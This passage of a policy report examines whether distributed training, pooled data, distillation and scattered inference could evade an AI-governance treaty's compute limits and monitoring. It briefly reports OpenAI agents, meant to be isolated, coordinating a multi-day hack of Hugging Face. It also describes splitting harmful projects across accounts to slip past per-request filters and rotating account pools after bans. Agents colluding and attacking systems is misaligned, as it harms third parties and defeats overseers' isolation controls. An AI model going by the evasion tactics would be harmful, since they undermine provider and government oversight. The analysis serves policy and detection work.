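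Rahman treats Covenant-72B as a check on the simulator because it matched LLaMA-2-70B with fewer training tokens. The run confirms that nodes connected over the internet can stay busy, but Covenant-72B had better training text than LLaMA-2-70B, which could have hidden a loss of quality from pooling.

### What slower connections would do

Rahman also calculated the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at other connection speeds.

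| Link speed | Nodes | Parameters | Inner steps | η | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 (16 GH200s each) | 310 billion | 4 | 0.42 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mbps | 168 (50 A100s each) | 250 billion | 61 | 0.15 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | $119 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 (16 GH200s each) | 160 billion | 19 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 (16 H100s each) | 91 billion | 7 | 0.54 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | $19 million |
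| 1 gigabit/s | 16 (16 H100s each) | 91 billion | 2 | 0.82 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |

The cost depends little on the assumed 100 Mbps. With average American connections (310 Mbps down and 57 up) it is the same $31 million, and with average Chinese ones it is $34 million. Only much slower links make a large difference. At 10 Mbps, the model has to be split between nodes, and the chips are idle about 99% of the time. The 3,082 nodes could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 740 days, but the run uses only 2.4 × 10²⁵ of them.

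Faster links make the run cheaper but can make the model worse. At 300 Mbps, the cheapest choice is the H100, which has less memory, so the model is smaller and quality-adjusted compute falls by about 30%. The drop occurs because the table shows the cheapest way to reach a given amount of equivalent compute. A developer who cared about the model's abilities would pay for more memory.

### Data, time and reliability

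Rahman names three assumptions that favor the developer: unlimited fresh text, willingness to train for years, and nodes that all finish on time.

The $31 million run would need about 29 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, so a rich developer could probably find enough data. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would face a serious shortage, because the largest model that fits on a node under the limit has about 240 billion parameters and would need 69 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The developer would have to reuse text, for which the simulator includes no penalty, or split a larger model across nodes.

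A two-year run is also far longer than normal. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says training runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and software risk becoming obsolete. Secrecy is another reason to hurry. Rahman replies that the configurations he analyzed would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months. That cannot be true of the cheapest ones, which only just reach their targets in 740 days. To reach the same targets in six months, a developer would have to buy about four times as many nodes and employ more people to install and maintain them.

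Late and broken nodes look like a smaller problem. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 544 chips would have about 190 failures in two years, or about one every four days. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the other nodes keep training while one is late or broken.

Rahman assumes 40% utilization but does not list this among the generous assumptions. Covenant-72B's contributors, who also worked over the internet, reached about 25% of their chips' theoretical maximum. At that rate, the $31 million run would cost about $49 million. The cost also depends on training in 8-bit numbers, since the same chips are half as fast at 16 bits.

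The developer must also obtain chips that no one is tracking. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that on the order of a million of the about 20 million AI chips produced cannot be traced to an owner. The $31 million run uses 544 chips, and $3.8 billion would buy about 67,000 GH200s, which is still less than a tenth of the untraceable total. Enough untracked hardware may therefore exist, though it is scattered among many owners and much of it may be unsuitable. But in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which previewed the study, MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a developer could then keep the operation secret under the treaty's full set of inspections, chip tracking and rewards for whistleblowers.

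### Responses so far

MIRI published the study on May 28, 2026, and presented it that July at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. No revised version seems to have appeared. One estimate differs from the April preview, in which MIRI wrote that limiting the memory of unregistered clusters would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run. Rahman puts the increase at roughly 50% for a 10²⁵ run.

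The published responses come mostly from people connected with MIRI. Barnett, a colleague of Rahman's, cites the study when he suggests that a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it were not, he would lower the number of chips that may go unregistered, which would mean more intrusive tracking. No outside group appears to have rerun the simulator against new experiments, although the code is public.

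The simulator's results depend heavily on its learning penalties, as a comparison with its predecessor shows. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) modeled chips that exchange data at every step over fast networks, so that distance slows training but doesn't reduce its quality. They calculated that 16 million graphics cards from 2012 could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months, at a cost of about $5 billion. A developer in that model can make up for weak chips simply by using more of them, whereas in Rahman's model each additional node helps less than the one before.

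In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by a MIRI researcher, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) asked whether an inspector could prevent training in a declared data center by limiting the links between its machines to 1 to 10 Mbps, which is enough for most inference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo on two machines with two A100s each, synchronizing every 500 steps. This cut the traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they concluded that the limit would still be effective against DiLoCo. Rahman's figures support that conclusion, since going from 100 to 10 Mbps multiplies the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about 90. However, an inspector can impose such a limit only on machines whose location is known, and the developer in Rahman's scenario has not declared any.

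## Can data and expertise held by many parties be pooled?

Several parties can train one model on their combined data without showing one another their data, and experiments so far suggest that the model loses little quality. Expertise is harder to combine, because a project needs every essential skill at once and people are slow to pass on practical skills.

### Training on data that stays with its owners

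Much useful data is private. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, car telemetry and CCTV recordings, which owners hesitate to give to AI developers. Privacy laws also limit what hospitals and banks may share. Federated learning avoids the need to share data by sending the model to each data holder.

The cycle is the same as DiLoCo's, but the purpose is to protect privacy rather than save bandwidth. Each data holder trains a copy of the model on its own records and returns only the change in the weights to a coordinator, which usually counts changes from holders with more data more heavily.

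The returned changes can still reveal something about the data. Holders can encrypt them so that the coordinator learns only the total, or add random noise that hides the influence of any single record, a technique called differential privacy. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) say in *FlexOlmo* that few developers use federated learning for language models, because synchronizing takes a lot of resources and the results are poorer. The poorer results may be less of a problem than they were, since DiLoCo worked well with replicas that trained on different kinds of text.

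### Joining parts that different owners trained

Shi and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), let each data owner train a separate part of the model and then joined the parts. They used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router chooses which parts, called experts, process each token. Developers normally train the router and experts together on all the data, which separate owners cannot do.

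The team first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert, which starts out identical to the public one. The owner trains the new expert on the private data while keeping the public expert and the layers the two experts share frozen. Because every owner's expert is trained alongside the same frozen one, the experts are compatible when someone later combines them. Without this step, the average test score was 38.8 instead of 46.7.

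The router also has to work without joint training. Each owner supplies a vector rᵢ, which starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents and changes as the expert trains. For a token with internal representation x, the router computes a score for each expert:

scoreᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The model sends the token to the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. The constant bᵢ is negative to compensate for each expert having competed only with the public expert during training, not with the other owners' experts. Adding an owner's expert and vector to the model adds that owner's data, and deleting them removes the data's influence completely.

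The table shows results with three owners' datasets (math, code and educational text).

| Model | Average of all tests | MMLU | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Math expert alone | 42.5 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Best earlier way of merging models | 43.4 | 59.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Trained on all data together, same compute | 46.3 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
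| Trained on all data together, twice the compute | 51.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo did slightly better than a model that had access to all the data and used the same compute, but that model processed only half as much text. FlexOlmo did somewhat worse than a model trained on all the data with twice the compute.

Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo improved on the public model by an average of 41%. Its average score rose by less, 30% in this test and 24% (from 42.4 to 52.4) in a larger test with seven owners' datasets. Math and code account for about half of the gain in the larger test. On MMLU, the score rose only from 55.9 to 60.4.

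The experiment involved no real data owners. Shi and colleagues prepared all seven datasets themselves, mostly from material that is or used to be public, so the results are weak evidence of whether real hospitals or publishers would cooperate. To test whether outsiders could recover an owner's text, they gave the models the opening words of 10,000 documents from the math data and sampled ten continuations of each. The math expert alone reproduced 1.6% of the documents, the combined model 0.7%, and a model not trained on the data 0.1%. They recommend differential privacy for owners who cannot accept even that much leakage.

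An owner needs little hardware to take part. Training the public model took three days on 512 H100s, and each owner trains on a twentieth as many tokens. At the same speed per GPU, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would finish in about five days, or perhaps ten, because each token passes through two experts. Somebody still has to supply the public model, and training it used most of the compute.

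### Could a data pool restore what developers leave out?

Some developers remove sensitive biological material from their training text so the model never learns it. FlexOlmo's math results suggest that a data owner could fill such a gap. The public model could barely do math, and adding a single expert raised its score from 8.1 to about 50. If one owner has enough of the missing material, restoring the ability may not require pooling.

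The comparison with math is limited because math text is plentiful. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens, while the sensitive biology literature is small and scattered. Filtering training data has also held up fairly well in direct tests. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, reported that models trained on filtered text resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject. The models could still use such information when it appeared in their prompt, so filtering does not help much against someone who already has the documents.

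No published experiment seems to have pooled sensitive biological data from several holders to see what a model would learn. Most holders are laboratories and health agencies, which have legal and professional reasons to refuse to share their data. But in a federated project, no participant sees all the data, and a laboratory could contribute without knowing what the finished model can do.

Shi and colleagues' design could also let a cautious developer put sensitive material in a separate expert and give only approved users access to that expert. This works as long as the developer keeps the expert's weights private.

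### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A developer who lacks good data can get it from a better model. In distillation, a weaker model (the student) trains on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Companies routinely distill their own large models to make cheaper versions.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. The model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. On competition problems, worked solutions brought it to between 12% and 16%, not much better than the 11% it reached from final answers. The model learned to copy easy reasoning far better than hard reasoning, though a larger model might do better.

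Distillation is also the best-documented case of many small amounts of data adding up to something valuable. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of under 700 per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

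In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to a fourth company, Alibaba, had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives larger figures for the following months.

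| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection. Traffic per account varied widely. At Alibaba's peak, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

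### How Anthropic noticed

Most of the individual requests looked harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaign became visible when hundreds of accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic identified the companies by comparing IP addresses and request metadata, and other firms that had seen the same actors sometimes confirmed the result.

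In the Alibaba case, the accounts all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them as a single operation, according to *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

Anthropic could make these connections because every account sent its requests to the same company. Nobody can monitor chips that belong to many owners in the same way. But Anthropic didn't end the campaigns by finding the accounts. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic soon moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization and ban them together, and it can require users to prove their identity.

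Its account-level methods work less well when the users are real. Some services that resell access to Claude save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts bought this way. The conversations come from thousands of people using Claude for ordinary purposes, so there may be no coordinated prompts to find.

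Researchers have proposed defenses that target the combined data instead of the separate accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) links the randomness in a model's answers across accounts that ask similar questions, so that someone with many accounts gets largely repetitive answers while a person with one account still gets independent ones. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead adjust the teacher model's choice of words so that a student model trained on its answers shows a detectable statistical pattern.

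A third method tests for the teacher's influence after the student is trained. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports detection scores of 0.97 and 1.00, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The students had at most about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in the alleged campaigns.

### How far the accusations hold up

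The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check them without its records. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defense agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that, according to the advisory, billions of tokens were taken from several American companies' models. A main training run uses trillions, so distillation on this scale is much better suited to post-training than to building a model from scratch.

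China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Moonshot declined to comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures. In the same newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly.

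These replies mostly dispute whether distillation is wrong, and they do not offer another explanation for the networks of accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a normal method, but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms.

It is less clear how much the campaigns improved the student models. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also reports his view that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

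Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. If this is right, removing sensitive subjects from the teacher's answers would give limited protection. Anthropic has published no figures for the effect, and the companies it accuses have large computing clusters of their own. A small group could collect answers more easily than it could train a strong model on them.

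### Why skills are harder to combine

Expertise is harder to pool than data, which can be copied from many sources into a single file. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. Newcomers usually pick it up by working beside someone who already has it. People scattered across several cities have little opportunity to do this, even if they share manuals.

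Coordination also takes more effort as a group grows. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and fifty people form 1,225. Strength in other skills does not make up for a missing essential one, and a secret project cannot advertise for the specialist it lacks. Every recruit also adds to the risk of a leak.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees. Its chemists made the sarin, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. In a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues found that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start weapons programs but distorted how members developed and judged them.

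States have managed to divide such work among far more people. According to Anthropic's September account, the Soviet organization Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. But Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that keeping teams apart for secrecy stopped them from learning from one another. Biopreparat could work despite this because it had decades and a state's budget, which a small network would lack.

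### Does AI help make up for missing skills?

An AI model could in principle replace the absent expert, and models already come close on written questions. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But written questions do not test whether a beginner can carry out the work by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has the same limitation, because its 57 novices answered questions and wrote code without entering a laboratory.

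*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of hands-on work, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models along with the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Each participant worked alone, without instructions or human help, and had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off.

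Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure. The difference is not meaningful. On the easiest of the three, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The models helped less with a task that required choosing the right DNA sequences, because they often gave wrong ones. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

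So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A longer trial might have shown a larger difference in the final results.

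The trial supports the idea that one missing skill blocks the whole project. More than half of the participants learned to grow cells, but only about 6% completed all three central tasks. The trial also suggests one way that adding people helps. If ten such people worked separately, each with an independent 6% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one would finish is about 45%. But if each also had a 10% chance of exposing the project, the chance of exposure would be 65%. A secret group would also have to find its own laboratory and materials, which the trial's organizers provided.

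Hong and colleagues tested individuals, so their results cannot show how a team with complementary skills would perform. The AI models in the study are also well over a year old, and newer ones are much stronger. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. No published trial of similar size seems to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models.

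AI already fills gaps in expertise more convincingly in software. In its September account, Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that already had hardware and some expertise, and used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic also reports that single operators have run computer intrusions against many victims, which would have required several specialists a year earlier. When a project takes place entirely on computers, a team of AI agents can do much of the work, and nobody has to learn a manual skill.

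### Noticing a project whose parts look harmless

People can divide a harmful project among models or accounts so that each one receives only a harmless part. A filter that checks one request at a time will miss some of these projects, so the provider has to compare requests over time and across accounts.

Anthropic's September cases are the most recent public evidence on how well this works. The group in Yemen spread its work over many sessions. Filters blocked many but not all of its requests, and Anthropic uncovered the project through a wider investigation. Another user was buying goods for Russian defense customers, and each request for a price or a supplier looked like routine office work. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had possible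 military uses.

These are only the cases Anthropic caught, so we can't tell from them how many it missed. They show that a company can sometimes recognize a whole project from its parts, provided it keeps records and can tell which accounts belong together. But some business customers have agreements that stop the provider from storing their conversations. One platform that Anthropic investigated in May 2026 served dozens of life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions, partly through a service that stored no conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days.

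A project that uses several companies' models is even harder to recognize, because each company sees only the requests sent to its own models. Anthropic says it shares technical details with other AI developers and with governments, which helps once one of them has noticed something. None of them can see requests to a model that a group runs on its own machines. According to Anthropic, one Chinese military researcher was already running such a model alongside Claude and had connected it to the targeting software that Claude had helped write.

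## Can scattered machines run an advanced model at a dangerous scale?

Scattered machines can already run advanced open-weight models. If each machine or small group of machines can hold the model, pooling them wastes little computing power because each copy answers requests independently. But more copies do not always make the system more capable, since they can all fail at the same problem.

### Why memory matters most

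A language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read every weight the model uses from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so one H100 can generate at most 52 tokens a second for a single user. That takes about 3.3 trillion operations a second, a third of 1% of the chip's peak speed.

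Operators use the chip more efficiently by answering many requests together, because the chip can apply each weight to all of them before fetching the next.

Mixture-of-experts models fetch fewer parameters for each token than other models of the same size, but they need just as much memory. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* that its model of the same name has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts. For each token, the model uses 16 of those experts and some shared parts, a total of 104 billion parameters. The other experts still have to be in memory because the next token may need them. Such a model suits a machine with a lot of memory and a fairly slow processor.

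### Splitting one copy among several machines

If no single machine can hold the whole model, several can split it in a pipeline, as in training. Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM this way on consumer graphics cards in different places, at about one token a second.

Delay is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. In a model as wide as Kimi K3, each machine passes on 7,168 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, that is 14 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps home connection can upload in 2 milliseconds. But each token has to pass through every machine before the next one can start, and a message between two homes may take 50 milliseconds to arrive. GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes up about 470 gigabytes at 4 bits, enough to fill 15 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. If each card were in a different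 home, the delays would add up to 0.75 seconds per token, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would take about two hours.

The machines can work on other requests in the meantime, so their total output may be much higher. Long prompts cause a separate delay, because each machine would need 15 seconds to upload its results for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

Machines in the same room avoid most of the delay. Nvidia (2026) connected eight of its DGX Spark desktop computers, with 128 gigabytes of memory each, and ran the full GLM-5.3 on them. They generated 31 tokens a second for one user and 67 in total for eight users at once. Going by Nvidia's advertised speeds, the eight together have about as much computing power as one H100, so counting them in H100-equivalents would greatly understate what they can run.

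Splitting a model across machines reduces their total output, even on a fast local network. Qwen3.8-27B fits on a single DGX Spark, which generated about 12 tokens a second. Eight machines sharing one copy generated 52, whereas eight machines with a copy each would generate about 96 in total. Splitting therefore makes sense when the model is too big for one machine or when somebody needs a single answer quickly.

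### How many copies could a pool run?

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is built on Kimi K3 and is the same size, was the leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026. It scored 337 on an index, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. MIRI's treaty proposal would leave 16 H100s unregistered, but they don't have enough memory to hold the weights. Fifty A100s also stay under the proposal's limit, and they have enough memory for two copies.

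Thirteen DGX Sparks could barely hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 16 would leave room for the working memory that each request needs. Eight machines running Qwen together fetched about 700 gigabytes of weights a second, and Kimi needs 52 gigabytes per token at 4 bits. At that rate, Kimi would generate very roughly 13 tokens a second, or up to 27 if 16 machines fetched twice as much.

The table shows how many copies would fit on 120,000 H100s, about 1% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. It assumes that the chips are in ordinary eight-chip servers and that the servers running each copy are in the same building.

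| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 753 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Size of the weights | 470 gigabytes | 1,560 gigabytes |
| DGX Sparks per copy | 8 | 13 to 16 |
| H100s per copy | 8 | 24 |
| Copies on 120,000 H100s | 15,000 | 5,000 |

These are upper limits. Tom's Hardware cites a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that lists 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3. At 64 chips per copy, the pool would hold about 1,900 copies. Each copy can serve several agents at once, though, so there could be many more agents than copies. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

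### When do many copies add a new ability?

The danger of some harms, such as spam or phishing, comes from their volume, so each extra copy of the model adds to it. It is harder to say when many copies can do something that one copy cannot.

The simplest way to use scattered machines is to have them try the same problem repeatedly. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists results on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 29.8% of them in an average attempt and 39% in at least one of five attempts. If every puzzle were equally hard and each attempt independent, five attempts would have solved 83%. The actual figure is much lower because the model mostly fails on the same puzzles each time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 43.2% in a single attempt, more than the weaker model solved in five.

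Repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. That is easy with software exploits, which either work or don't. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 wrote working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each cost roughly $1,000. This is the same model that runs on eight desktop computers. But closed models are still much better at this work. On ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 15.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro 20.7 and GPT-6 Astra 42.4, according to IT之家.

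When nobody can check the answers, the agents can vote or debate, but this helps less if they make the same mistakes. A standard statistical formula shows why. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, then N agents are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between agents, a thousand of them provide only as much evidence as just under five independent agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how the effective number of independent agents grows with team size. It fits a growth exponent, β, to that number. The closer β is to zero, the less further agents help, and a value near zero means the team has hit a ceiling.

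Studies disagree on whether a team beats one agent that uses the same amount of compute. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave both the same number of reasoning tokens and found that single agents did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts. *PACE* (2026) breaks those results down by token budget. Debating agents were 7.7 points ahead at 100 tokens, too few for either side to finish its reasoning, but 2.3 to 3.5 points behind at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

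*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite on two broad sets of reasoning questions. Having several agents propose answers and others combine them raised accuracy by 2.7% over a majority vote with similar compute. The largest gain was 7.1 points, at about 20 times the compute of a single answer, though five times the compute achieved most of that gain. The study measured compute by running time, including time spent fetching weights, which may favor agents that run side by side. Either way, the differences are small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

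Teams gain much more on jobs they can divide into parts and check. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote programs and machine-checked proofs that the programs were correct. One team of agents split each proof into smaller goals and shared its progress. Giving that team more compute worked better than starting a second, independent team until the first team had made about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked one step at a time, that point came at about 22 calls.

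*Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes an ordinary software project with a much larger team. Prime Intellect had 2,209 GLM-5.3 agents translate its coding program into Rust, which took two weeks and 228.7 billion tokens. For each feature, one agent planned the work, a second wrote the code, a third looked for faults and a fourth ran tests. Automatic tests could check the new program by comparing its behavior with the old one's. Few dangerous projects have a finished version to compare against, and a computer can't check laboratory work by itself.

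The agents exchanged 16,758 messages, fewer than eight each, so a similar team could work from scattered machines without much traffic between them. The project used an average of 189,000 tokens a second. If the agents had only been reading, about 120 of Nvidia's eight-machine clusters, or about 1,000 desktop computers, could have handled that rate. Handling it would have taken about 2,800 clusters if they had only been writing. Coding agents usually read far more than they write, so the lower figure is probably closer.

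Agents may also combine their work without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same name that about 1,200 agents took part.

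### Switching off a model after release

A company can shut down agents that run on its own computers. But once it publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded, so a government that wanted to stop the model would have to stop the machines running it.

Kryś and colleagues argue that governments could still do this for most open-weight models. Running one at scale takes specialized chips, which cost more than most people or groups can afford and are mostly in central clusters. A government could therefore go to the cluster's owner.

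They warn that a true peer-to-peer network would have no such owner to approach. Its machines would divide the work among themselves, check one another's results with cryptographic proofs, and give new members whatever they needed to start. If one machine failed or the police seized it, the others could reorganize and carry on. Kryś and colleagues consider this a greater problem when the model acts as an agent. Developers of decentralized AI have also recognized the problem but have no clear solution.

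Hardware has changed since Kryś and colleagues made their argument about specialized chips in 2025. A single copy of GLM-5.3 can now run on eight desktop computers, which a small company could afford, instead of a central cluster, so the argument no longer holds for one copy of that model. It is still a good argument for thousands of copies, or for the strongest models. In the Mozilla figures that Tom's Hardware cites, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. According to Mozilla's report, Kimi K3 is open, but most of those who have it can't run it.

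A peer-to-peer network of small machines would also need spare hardware. Suppose 15 machines each hold one part of GLM-5.3 and each is independently online 87% of the time. All 15 would be online together only 12% of the time. With two machines for each part, the model would be available 77% of the time, and with three, 97%. The spare machines could handle other requests when everything was working, but the network would need 45 machines to run even one copy reliably.

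### Exposed servers and stolen access

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default, only its owner's computer can reach it, but some owners open it to the internet, where anyone can use it without a password. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 servers exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the observed activity, and about 5,000 capable ones were online 87% of the time on average.

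Other counts are lower. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports 36,769 exposed AI services of various kinds, only 2% of which required a login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026. SentinelLABS counted every server it saw over many months, including the 36% that appeared only once, so its total is a poor guide to how many an attacker could use on a given day.

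Outsiders had left traces on 4,209 (55%) of the servers that Rapid7 found. Many of these traces were only markers showing that somebody had tested the server. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a similar pattern on 14 decoy servers, which received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses were used to request generated output from a model. Most requests checked which models and software versions were available.

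One group of attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026).

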